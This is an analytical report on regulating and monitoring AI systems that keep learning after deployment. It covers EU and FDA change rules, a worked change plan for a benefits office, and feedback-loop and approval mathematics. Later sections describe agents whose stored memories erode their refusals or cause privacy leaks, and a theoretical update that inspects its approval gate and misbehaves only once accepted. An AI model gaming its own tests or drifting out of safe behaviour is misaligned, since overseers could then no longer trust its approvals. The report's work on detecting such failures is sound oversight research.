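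If the office then let its ranking tool learn every night, neither result would change much. In Canada, the office would change its answer to one of nine questions in an area worth 15 of the 169 points. In Singapore, autonomy depends mainly on an agent's instructions and human involvement, and both could stay the same while the ranking changed.

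## Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators who approve products before sale watch later changes more closely than the Canadian and Singaporean rules require, because people may otherwise use a version that nobody tested. The European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, both let a developer describe future changes in advance, and those changes then need no new approval.

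### Adaptiveness in legal definitions

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its recitals describe adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a locked model also counts as AI. Under the OECD's definition, revised in 2023, systems also vary in autonomy and in adaptiveness after deployment. Neither definition attaches a duty to adaptiveness, and the AI Act sets out its duties in later articles.

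The British government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, defined AI by two characteristics, "adaptivity" and "autonomy". Adaptivity is broader than the European term "adaptiveness", which concerns whether a system's behaviour changes over time. The British term covers systems trained once as well as those trained continually, because both find patterns that people cannot easily discern, which makes their behaviour hard to explain. A locked model is therefore adaptive in the British sense but not in the European one.

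Britain still has no general AI statute and has asked its existing regulators to apply a set of principles. Its medicines regulator has gone further on systems that change, joining the FDA and Health Canada in 2023 to publish principles for change plans, under which developers must define anticipated modifications clearly and make them verifiable, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

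The EU wrote its rules into binding law but has postponed them. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirmed the delay. The high-risk rules will apply to public benefits from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. There is therefore no record yet of how the EU's rules on changing systems work in practice.

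### When a change creates a new system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law treats the modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment.

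The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that continue to learn: changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exception, a system that learned daily might need a new assessment every day. The exception makes sense if the initial assessment covered the range of versions the system could become. The 2026 regulation also amended Article 43, but *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), written in October, describes the exception as still applying.

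For AI systems used in public benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It can therefore write its own list of permitted changes, approve the list and then rely on it. The Act also doesn't specify how detailed the list must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. A provider might write only that it will retrain the model on new data, which would leave almost nothing to assess.

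CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows that many ordinary updates are hard to classify. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which both have an interest in how updates are classified. In one example, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for some groups. It might also lower the shortlist cut-off on a settings page, without changing any code or training data. CERRE considers both cases ambiguous and recommends that regulators publish examples of changes that do and do not count.

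The settings page would also matter in a benefits office. If staff lowered the score at which the office investigates a claim, many more tenants could wait weeks for their money, even though the model hadn't changed.

A planned update to one system can also harm a different system that has not changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to set off alarms on the ward, with thresholds based on that score. The supplier of the scoring system recalibrates its model under an approved plan and makes it more accurate. The alarms may then work worse, because their maker tested them with the old scores.

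AI agents raise a further problem because their stored notes can change their behaviour without retraining. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) asks whether this gradual drift counts as a series of changes determined in advance, and finds that the Commission has not addressed the question. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* proposes a way to avoid this problem for agents that work on credit applications. The developer freezes the language model and lets only the software around it change, within a fixed range of edits and under a fixed rule for accepting them. The provider can then document every version the agent could reach, which would give an assessor something definite to examine, but the agent loses much of what it might have learned from experience.

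### Feedback loops and steady performance

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence later inputs. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says they must also address any remaining loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". A benefits office that investigates only high-scoring claims could partly comply by also investigating twenty randomly chosen claims a week, which would give the model some data on the errors it misses.

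*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reads this duty as applying specifically to online learning. It adds that feedback loops can also harm locked models, because their outputs change the environment they work in, and that the general duty of accuracy may then apply. Scheduled retraining does not fit neatly into either case. If the office retrains its model every January on the investigations that last year's model prompted, it creates the same loop as online learning, but a slower one. A supplier could still argue that the model does not "continue to learn" because it is locked for the rest of the year.

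Article 15 also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, without defining the word. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* suggests it could mean low variance in a measure such as accuracy. By that measure, a system that improved every month would count as less consistent than one whose accuracy stayed mediocre, so a minimum level of performance would be a better test.

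Even a permitted change can mislead the people who work with a system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which users cannot tell why the same input now produces a different output. Officials who have learned that a model handles self-employed claimants badly may keep correcting its drafts for these claimants after an update has fixed the problem, and miss a new problem elsewhere. Announcing every update would overload users, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose reporting only changes that pass a threshold of importance for users' work. The AI Act sets no such threshold for changes that stay within the original assessment.

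### The FDA's change plans

The FDA has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. In 2022 Congress authorised what the FDA calls predetermined change control plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer can submit a plan along with its device, and the FDA reviews both together. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. FDA staff explained the nearly identical policy of December 2024 in a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). A plan has three parts:

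- The description of modifications lists each planned change, including whether it happens automatically and whether it reaches every device or only some.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass mark for each change in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, compared with the device as it was before any of them.

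Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA considers three kinds of change generally suitable: better measured performance after retraining on the same kind of data, new sources or limited new types of input, and use for a particular group within the patients already covered. The device must keep its intended use. Automatic updates are possible, but the FDA suggests manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

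Before releasing a change, a manufacturer checks whether the plan lists it and whether the new version followed the protocol and passed. If so, the manufacturer releases and documents the update. Otherwise, it will probably need a new submission. In the webinar's example, a device highlights possible cancers during imaging, and its plan allows faster detection if accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer can release an update that makes the device 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, but it can't use the plan to introduce a new dose of the imaging drug used with the device, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

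*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update of this kind. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 found 37 of the 83, up from 34 with version 1. It also correctly cleared 88.0% of the patients without the disease, up from 86.6%.

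These gains could be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse. Version 2 met this requirement because the confidence interval for the change in detection ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. Version 1 remains in use for patients without a lung capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300.

Ten points is a generous margin for a tool that finds fewer than half of the cases, since a new version could miss about eight more of the 83 patients. Small permitted losses could also add up if each version were compared only with the one before it. Fibresolve's protocol limits this by requiring every version to detect more than 30% of cases and clear more than 80% of other patients. Some of the people who reported the results work for the manufacturer, and the public has to rely on the FDA's review of the plan for an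 outside check.

Few manufacturers use these plans. The consultancy Innolitics counted plans for 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, or 10%. Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers did without one between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Many may not intend to change their devices much.

Continuous learning is rarer still. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, but *AEGIS* describes devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that manufacturers in Europe often sell models that never change, partly because of the cost of reassessment. Strict rules on change can therefore reduce learning, including updates that would have corrected for drift.

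### What carries over to a government's own systems

In all of this, government regulates a product that someone else makes. Fibresolve shows that a company can update a medical tool under a plan, but it is not evidence about public bodies that update systems they use on their own citizens.

An agency could use the same basic method by listing the permitted changes, setting the pass mark before it sees the results and keeping the old version available. It could do this whatever the system's level of autonomy. Fibresolve only advises doctors, but its maker needed permission to change it because a worse version can mislead a doctor who relies on its advice.

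An agency that wrote and approved its own plan would need a reviewer from outside the team, such as an auditor or another agency, because it would otherwise be checking its own work, as a provider does under the EU's internal procedure. It would also have less reliable answers to test its system against. Surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of the patients in the Fibresolve study, which helped establish the right diagnosis. A benefits office can compare its model only with officials' decisions, which may be wrong or biased. Parliament can also change the rules for housing benefit, so old test cases go out of date in a way that old lung scans mostly do not.

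### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier may replace the language model that an office uses for its letters, and the office may find out only afterwards. CERRE lists such a replacement among its ambiguous cases. Whether it counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it.

Who has to make that judgment depends on who built the system. If the office bought a finished high-risk product, the supplier is the provider and has to make it. But CERRE explains that a company that builds a recruiting tool on a licensed general-purpose model becomes the provider of a high-risk system. An office that built its own tool for deciding claims on such a model would also be the provider, and would have to assess changes to the model that it neither made nor chose. The AI Act requires such a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on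 the information and technical access the provider needs. That agreement is the natural place to require suppliers to give notice of changes.

Procurement rules are clearer about notice of an update than about the right to refuse one. In the United States, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22) directs agencies to require notice from vendors before they add new AI features or components to a service under contract. The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers are voluntary and largely turn the AI Act's high-risk requirements into contract terms. The Act requires providers to describe in their instructions the changes they determined in advance, so a buyer should at least know what the provider planned.

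Canada's directive requires a department to update its impact assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. A new model that does the same job might not trigger that duty, even if it refused different people than the old one did.

With notice alone, the office knows when its drafts will change but cannot prevent it. To control the timing, it needs version pinning, which keeps the service on one version until the office agrees to move. Suppliers eventually retire old models, though, so pinning can only delay the change. If a retest takes six weeks, the contract should guarantee at least six weeks of early access to the new version. It should also keep the old version running for some time after the switch, in case the new one fails in use.

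### A change plan for the benefits office

Suppose the housing benefit office uses the version of its system that drafts decisions. A model trained on past claims recommends granting or refusing, a supplier's language model writes the letter, and an official signs. The office wants to retrain the first model every quarter. Its plan could start by separating routine changes from those that need a new approval:

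| Proposed change | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the latest 24 months of claims, with the same inputs | Yes, if the new version passes the test |
| New rent or income limits set by law | Yes; staff enter these as fixed values |
| A new data source, such as bank records | No |
| A new type of claim, such as shared custody | No |
| Sending letters without an official's signature | No |
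| A different language model from the supplier | No |

For the test, two officials separately decide 2,000 past claims without seeing any drafts, and a third settles their disagreements. The team that trains the model never sees these claims. Suppose 1,500 of them deserve a grant, and the originally approved version wrongly refuses 45 of those, or 3%. Every later version must be compared with the original, because comparing it with last quarter's version would let small losses accumulate.

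Under the plan, the office must be 95% confident that wrongful refusals have risen by less than one percentage point. Only claims on which the two versions differ affect the result. If the new version wrongly refuses *b* claims that the old one got right, and corrects *c* of the old one's wrongful refusals, the estimated rise is (*b* − *c*)/1,500. The 95% upper confidence limit is roughly that figure plus 1.645 × √(*b* + *c*)/1,500.

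With 18 new errors and 15 corrections, the estimated rise is 0.2 points and the upper limit is 0.83, so the new version passes. With 28 new errors and 15 corrections, the estimated rise is 0.87 points, which is still below one point, but the upper limit is 1.59. The new version fails because the office can't rule out a rise of more than one point.

The office also needs to check smaller groups, such as large families, and might allow each a margin of two points. If the versions differ as often as in the first example, the test needs about 150 deserving claims from each group. With fewer, a version could not pass even if the test measured no change. The office would have to deliberately add claims from small groups to the test.

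A named official approves each version that passes, and the system records the version number on every decision. Staff get a short note with examples of claims that the new version treats differently. Each week, officials decide 50 randomly chosen claims without seeing the model's drafts. This gives the office fresh test cases and training data that the model has not influenced.

The rollback rule also needs numerical thresholds. If officials normally overturn 10 of about 250 drafted refusals a week, the office could return to the previous version whenever they overturn 20 or more in a week. That would happen by chance about once in six years. But officials who have stopped reading the drafts will overturn nothing, so the 50 blind decisions provide a second trigger. Over four weeks, they would normally reveal four or five wrongful refusals in the drafts, and the office could also return to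 the previous version if they revealed ten.

Restoring the old version does not help people the new version has already harmed. The plan should also require the office to reopen every refusal the new version drafted, without waiting for claimants to appeal.

The office could automate the test and run it every night, but scheduled retraining would then be close to online learning. If the system also made decisions without a human, the French ban on self-revising algorithms might apply. The office would also test hundreds of versions a year on largely the same claims, and there is a mathematical proof that a system can pass a series of tests while getting worse.

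## Mathematical results on predicting a system that keeps learning

An office that tests a self-learning system has to infer how later, untested versions will behave. Mathematicians have worked out how much it can infer in several simplified settings. Many of their results put a limit on a total or a long-run average, but an overseer usually needs to know about a particular claim, week or group.

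### What a regret bound covers

The usual measure for online learning is regret. A loss is a penalty for a bad decision, and regret is the system's total loss over a series of cases minus the total loss of the best single fixed rule, chosen in hindsight, on the same cases.

A common method, online gradient descent, adjusts the rule after each case by a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that case. *Regret Analysis* (2025) proves that regret over *T* cases then grows no faster than √*T*. The proof requires steps that shrink over time and a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, so that stepping downhill leads towards the lowest point. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives square-root bounds for related methods. Such bounds hold for any sequence of cases, even if next month's claims do not resemble this month's.

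Suppose the bound for the benefits system is 2√*T* more wrong decisions than the best fixed rule over *T* claims. (Strictly, a count of wrong decisions is not a convex loss, and the bound would limit the expected number for a system that chooses partly at random.) Over 10,000 claims, the bound is 2 × 100 = 200, so if the best fixed rule would have got 500 claims wrong, the system can get at most 700 wrong. Over a million claims, the bound is 2,000. This is 0.2% of claims, down from 2%, so the system's average performance approaches that of the best fixed rule as the number of claims grows.

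Yet all 200 extra errors could fall on the office's 400 large families, half of whom would then get a wrong decision. The errors could also all fall in one of the ten weeks the office takes to handle 10,000 claims. A single group could even bear more than 200 extra errors, because regret is a net figure. The system could make 300 more errors than the fixed rule on large families and 100 fewer on everyone else, and still meet the bound.

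The comparison with a fixed rule is also weak when the right rule changes. Suppose Parliament changes the rent limit after 5,000 claims, so that any fixed rule gets at least 1,000 claims wrong. A system that makes 1,200 errors meets the bound, although an official who had read the new limit might have made very few. The shrinking steps make this worse, because they make the system slower to adapt as it handles more claims, though also easier to predict. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√*t*, the step after the 10,000th claim is a hundredth the size of the first.

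The standard bound also assumes that the system gets feedback on its performance in every case, which is not true if an office investigates only some claims.

### Feedback loops as an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this problem in software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. They modelled the records as an urn with one ball for each recorded crime. Two districts, A and B, have the same crime rate, but A starts with two records and B with one. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send their only officer to that ball's district and put the ball back, so a district's chance of getting the officer equals its share of the records. If the officer finds a crime, the police add a ball for that district.

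The first crime the officer finds is in A with probability 2/3, which makes the records 3 to 1 and raises A's share to 75%. With probability 1/3 it is in B, which makes them 2 to 2 and lowers A's share to 50%. The weighted average of these two shares is 2/3, the same as A's starting share. The same holds at every later step, so on average the records never move towards the true split of 50–50.

In any one city, A's share settles at a random level. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that this level follows a beta distribution set by the starting records. If the records start at 2 to 1, the chance that A's share ends below *x* is *x*². B then has a 25% chance of ending up with most of the patrols, and A has a 19% chance of getting more than nine-tenths of them. If the records start at 200 to 100, A's final share will very probably be between 61% and 72%. A long history makes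 the outcome easier to predict but makes the initial imbalance nearly permanent.

If the rates differ even slightly, the share of patrols that the urn model assigns to the area with the higher rate always tends to 100%. This happens, for example, when officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues take the right share for B to be its share of crime, which is 52.4%.

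That result describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. In a rough calculation that ignores chance, district B, which starts with one record against the other district's two, catches up only when each has about 2,000. It would need trillions of records to get nine-tenths of the patrols. Larger differences between districts speed up the shift. Forgetting old records also speeds it up, because each new record then carries more weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and deleted each record with a probability of 1% after every round. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the first district, whose correct share was 56.7%.

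Crimes that residents report limit the error considerably, because the reports arrive regardless of where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols. The error remains but no longer keeps growing. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

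Ensign and colleagues correct the records by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If district A gets 90% of visits and district B gets 10%, the police drop 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. Over 1,000 days with a crime rate of 10% in both districts, officers record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and keep 9 of each, which matches the equal crime rates. This discards 82 of the 100 records. The police could instead keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the records this way before feeding them to a version of the commercial program PredPol, its predictions varied around the correct ratio but remained noisy.

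A benefits office could weight the errors it finds in the same way, but only if every claim has some chance of being investigated, because weighting can't recover information about claims that nobody ever checks. Greece's COVID-19 border-testing system dealt with this by reserving some tests for types of traveller it had little data on.

### Retraining when predictions change outcomes

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes the police see but not how many crimes occur. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed predictions that change the outcome itself. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, it makes default more likely. They asked what happens if the bank keeps retraining its model on data that its previous model helped to produce.

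A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. Repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved by at least a minimum amount everywhere) and the data do not react too strongly to the model, meaning that *ε* < *γ*/*β*. *ε* is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For a model that predicts a single number and minimises squared error, *γ* equals *β*, so *ε* must be below 1.

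Suppose the benefits office predicts what share of tenants will fall behind on rent, and checks claims more slowly where it predicts a high share. Slow checks delay payments and cause arrears. If the actual share is 10% plus half the predicted share, *ε* is 0.5. A first prediction of 10% leads to arrears of 15%. The retrained model predicts 15%, which leads to 17.5%. The next round leads to 18.75%, and with further retraining arrears approach 20%. At 20%, the model is accurate and retraining no longer changes it. An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though arrears are twice the 10% that would occur if the predictions had no effect.

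Now suppose that predictions deter errors, because the office inspects more claims where it expects more mistakes. The actual error rate is 55% minus 1.2 times the predicted rate, so *ε* is 1.2. If each new prediction equals the last actual rate, an initial prediction of 20% leads to actual rates of 31%, 17.8%, 33.6% and 14.6%, with the swings growing each time. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example in which the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts at least one half, and always 1 otherwise. Retraining then produces predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and each version perfectly fits the data collected under the previous version but is completely wrong about the outcomes that follow its own predictions.

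They also proved that if any one of the three conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, also finds no general guarantee without all three. The guarantee doesn't cover most neural networks, because their losses are not convex in their weights. Retraining such a model may still settle, but an overseer can't assume that it will.

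*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining on data from earlier versions as well as the latest reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. In the deterrence example, the office could train each version on equal amounts of data from the last two. After predictions of 20% and 31%, the next four would be 24.4%, 21.8%, 27.3% and 25.6%, converging on 25%.

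A stable model is not always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the stable forecast is 62.5%, which exactly matches the resulting chance of heads. A forecast of 66.7% is slightly wrong but has a lower average squared error, because it makes the coin more lopsided and easier to predict. A benefits system optimized for accuracy in this way could reduce its error by making claimants' outcomes more predictable, whether or not that was good for them.

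### Decline through approved updates

Scheduled retraining lets an office reject a bad version, and the FDA's change plans rest on the same idea. The biostatisticians Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* whether a series of such approvals could still let a system decline. In drug trials, statisticians call decline through successive approvals bio-creep.

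If each update is allowed to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version before it, ten updates can lower a system's accuracy from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Harmful updates can also pass testing by chance. If a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates, the probability that at least one of 20 harmful updates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

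Jean Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies, with a margin of five points on both sensitivity (the share of true cases a model finds) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between them. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then declined and improved by turns. The final sensitivity was as follows:

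| Approval policy | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then go down and up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved model, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version with the original keeps the system from becoming worse than it was at the start, but does not protect later improvements. In the second simulation, the system improved by about ten points and could then lose most of that gain, because every version still beat the original. The benefits office's change plan has the same weakness, which the office could fix by also comparing each new version with the best one it has approved.

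The error budget in the last row limits the risk of errors caused by chance. In the simplest version, an office that plans 20 tests and wants a total risk of 5% allows each test a risk of 0.25%. It then needs a little over twice as many test cases to keep the same chance of recognising a real improvement. If testing continues indefinitely, a fixed budget eventually runs so low that hardly any updates pass. Jean Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 rounds. Even so, they conclude that an automatic policy cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up many good updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and let the automatic policy run in between.

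Their guarantee depends on conditions staying roughly the same. When they simulated a world in which the ranking of the models kept changing, the budgeted policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the model that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this limitation, noting that the earlier error control requires data from a single unchanging distribution.

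A more recent version of the budget covers an unlimited number of updates. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the *k*th test an error risk of *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. With *δ* at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The sum never exceeds 5%, so if each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement is at most 5%.

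Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a numerical task, each with 40 rounds. A quick screening test alone let through at least one useless or harmful update in 76.5% of runs. Their method let through none but needed about nine times as many evaluations, and an ordinary 5% test for each update did equally well with fewer. In four other simulations, their method made fewer errors than the ordinary test but produced worse systems in the end because it rejected more real improvements. Almost all the errors it avoided involved updates that would have made no difference. The chance of accepting a small real gain fell from 29% under a 5% test to less than 5% at the strictness their method applies to the tenth test. An office that followed this method for years would be well protected from bad updates but might stop improving.

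### What a test can miss

Approval tests also become less reliable when the office reuses them. Suppose the office tests 300 versions on the same 1,500 deserving claims, and each version would wrongly refuse 3% of such claims in the long run. Each should wrongly refuse about 45 claims in the test. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the luckiest version will probably refuse fewer than 30, and the office will mistake it for an improvement and install it.

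Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, identify a related danger in systems that can change the kind of rule they use. One of their examples is a polynomial classifier that raises its degree whenever this improves the fit. A polynomial of degree 19 in one variable can separate any 20 distinct cases in any pattern, including a random one, so a perfect score on those cases is no evidence about the next. Wang and colleagues proved that a system can keep a general guarantee of learning from limited data only if there is a cap on the complexity of all the rules it could ever reach. They recommend accepting a change only if the new version beats the old one by a set margin on separate data and stays under the cap. An overseer would therefore have to know which rules the system could reach, as well as the one it uses now.

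The limits are stricter when an update can take the test into account. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic gate that must accept every real improvement and reject every other update. They construct an update that first runs the gate on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, and allowing it some random errors does not help. A model retrained every quarter will not behave like this, but an agent that can write its own code and read its test might.

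A gate can avoid this trap, and give correct answers about the score it measures, if it examines only a limited amount of behaviour from a limited list of candidates. However, Moser and colleagues proved that a chain of updates can raise that score at every step while the true score falls at every step. For example, a benefits office might receive 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them from self-employed people, whom the test leaves out. Each update corrects ten errors among the other 8,000 claims and adds thirty among the self-employed. After ten updates, the test shows 100 fewer errors, but the office makes 200 more overall.

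### Detecting drift

Because approval tests can miss so much, an office also has to check a system while it runs, but frequent checks cause false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that testing a model every day at the usual 5% significance level will almost certainly give a false alarm within a year. If the daily tests were independent, they would produce about 18 false alarms a year. After that many, staff may be slower to investigate the next alarm.

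*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a method called testing by betting, which lets an office look at the results as often as it likes. Suppose 3% of the system's drafts are normally wrong, and officials check a random sample of claims without seeing the drafts. The office starts with one imaginary euro and bets that the error rate has risen. Each wrong draft doubles its money, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.969. At a 3% error rate the bet is fair, since 0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.969 is almost exactly 1. The office raises an alarm if it reaches 20 euros. If the error rate stays at or below 3%, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1 in 20.

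If the error rate doubles to 6%, the money reaches 20 euros after about 250 checked claims on average. An office that checks 50 claims a week would wait about five weeks for the alarm. If it processes a thousand claims a week in total, it would make about 150 additional errors in that time.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends such tests to models that update themselves. Its method monitors the sequence of versions instead of one fixed model, and does not need the correct answers. It tracks risk averaged over time, which can hide a short failure. After 40 weeks with an error rate of 3%, one week at 10% raises the average only to 3.2%.

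*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) explains that methods for monitoring a model without right answers to check against need assumptions about calibration, meaning how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. These methods use the model to fill in the missing answers, but a model that has drifted may no longer be well calibrated. The paper's own method needs no such assumption to limit false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) criticises one family of methods for reacting only after performance has fallen and for not identifying which patients are affected. In a benefits office, staff who received such an alarm would know to stop trusting the drafts but not whose claims to reopen.

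### Monitoring an agent's memory

An agent that stores notes poses the same problem even though its model doesn't change. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied office assistants that accumulate memories of ordinary work. They first ran an email agent on an old mailbox from the energy company Enron. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. Anyone who only counted the first agent's violations would have mistaken the effect of the changing emails for an effect of memory.

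To separate the two, they saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and gave the agent the same 40 requests each time, without letting it store them. They also ran the same model with no memory. One test simulated a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions over six semesters, and another simulated a medical practice. In these tests, the share of requests that led to violations caused by memory rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that search widely through old notes. It mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that keeps only recent notes. The researchers chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary use. The upward trend also appeared with randomly chosen requests.

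Al-Tawaha and colleagues then built a monitor that uses the notes an agent has retrieved to predict a violation before the agent replies. In the registrar test it caught 98% of violations, but its other scores imply that more than half of its warnings were false. It would suit an office that could respond to a warning with little effort, for instance by having the agent answer without its memory.

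Other experiments confirm that an agent can become less safe even when its weights don't change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that agents became less safe after gathering experience only from harmless tasks. For small language models whose weights change, *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed reference set to track how far each version has moved from the model's original behaviour.

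A benefits office could copy this approach by running the same test claims against its agent's memory every month. The number of test claims would limit how precisely the office could estimate the agent's failure rate. If the agent handled 40 of 40 correctly, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%.

### What the assumptions leave out

None of these theorems includes autonomy as a variable. The urn model behaves the same whether software dispatches the patrols or a sergeant follows the software's advice, and performative prediction requires only that decisions depend on predictions. The results do change when information comes from outside the loop, either from residents' crime reports or from claims that officials decide without seeing a draft. An official who signs drafts adds such information only if she sometimes reaches her own view.

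The theorems also assume that the standard a system is judged against is correct. If the officials whose decisions serve as the standard wrongly refuse self-employed claimants, a system could repeat their mistake and still have low regret, pass every comparison and never set off an alarm. Ensign and colleagues' correction has the same limit, since it removes the effect of uneven patrols but not the effect of officers recording more offences in one district than in another with equal crime.

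Someone must also choose the loss. A wrongful refusal and an overpayment of the same amount could count equally, or the refusal could count ten times as much because a tenant may lose her home. The mathematics works for either choice, but the two can lead to different systems. Claimants therefore learn very little from a report of low regret unless the office also publishes its loss.

Several quantities in the theorems are hard to measure. An office rarely knows *ε*, which is how strongly people react to its model. It could estimate *ε* by comparing outcomes under two versions of the model, but rents, laws and the mix of claimants may have changed in between. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever the office uses it. But claimants talk to each other and to advisers, and may respond differently to a model in its third year than in its first. Officials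 may also review its drafts less carefully by then.

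## Experiments on human supervisors and on updated models

Many oversight rules rely on an official to notice when a system goes wrong. For decades, psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. More recent experiments use tasks closer to government work, such as judging defendants, teachers and loan applicants.

### When the automation fails

In 2014 a team of psychologists combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of one function, such as analysing information, or takes over a later one, such as deciding. The team found that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Because taller trees fall harder, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper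 Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

The team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means more automation always went with a higher result, −1 means it always went with a lower one, and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
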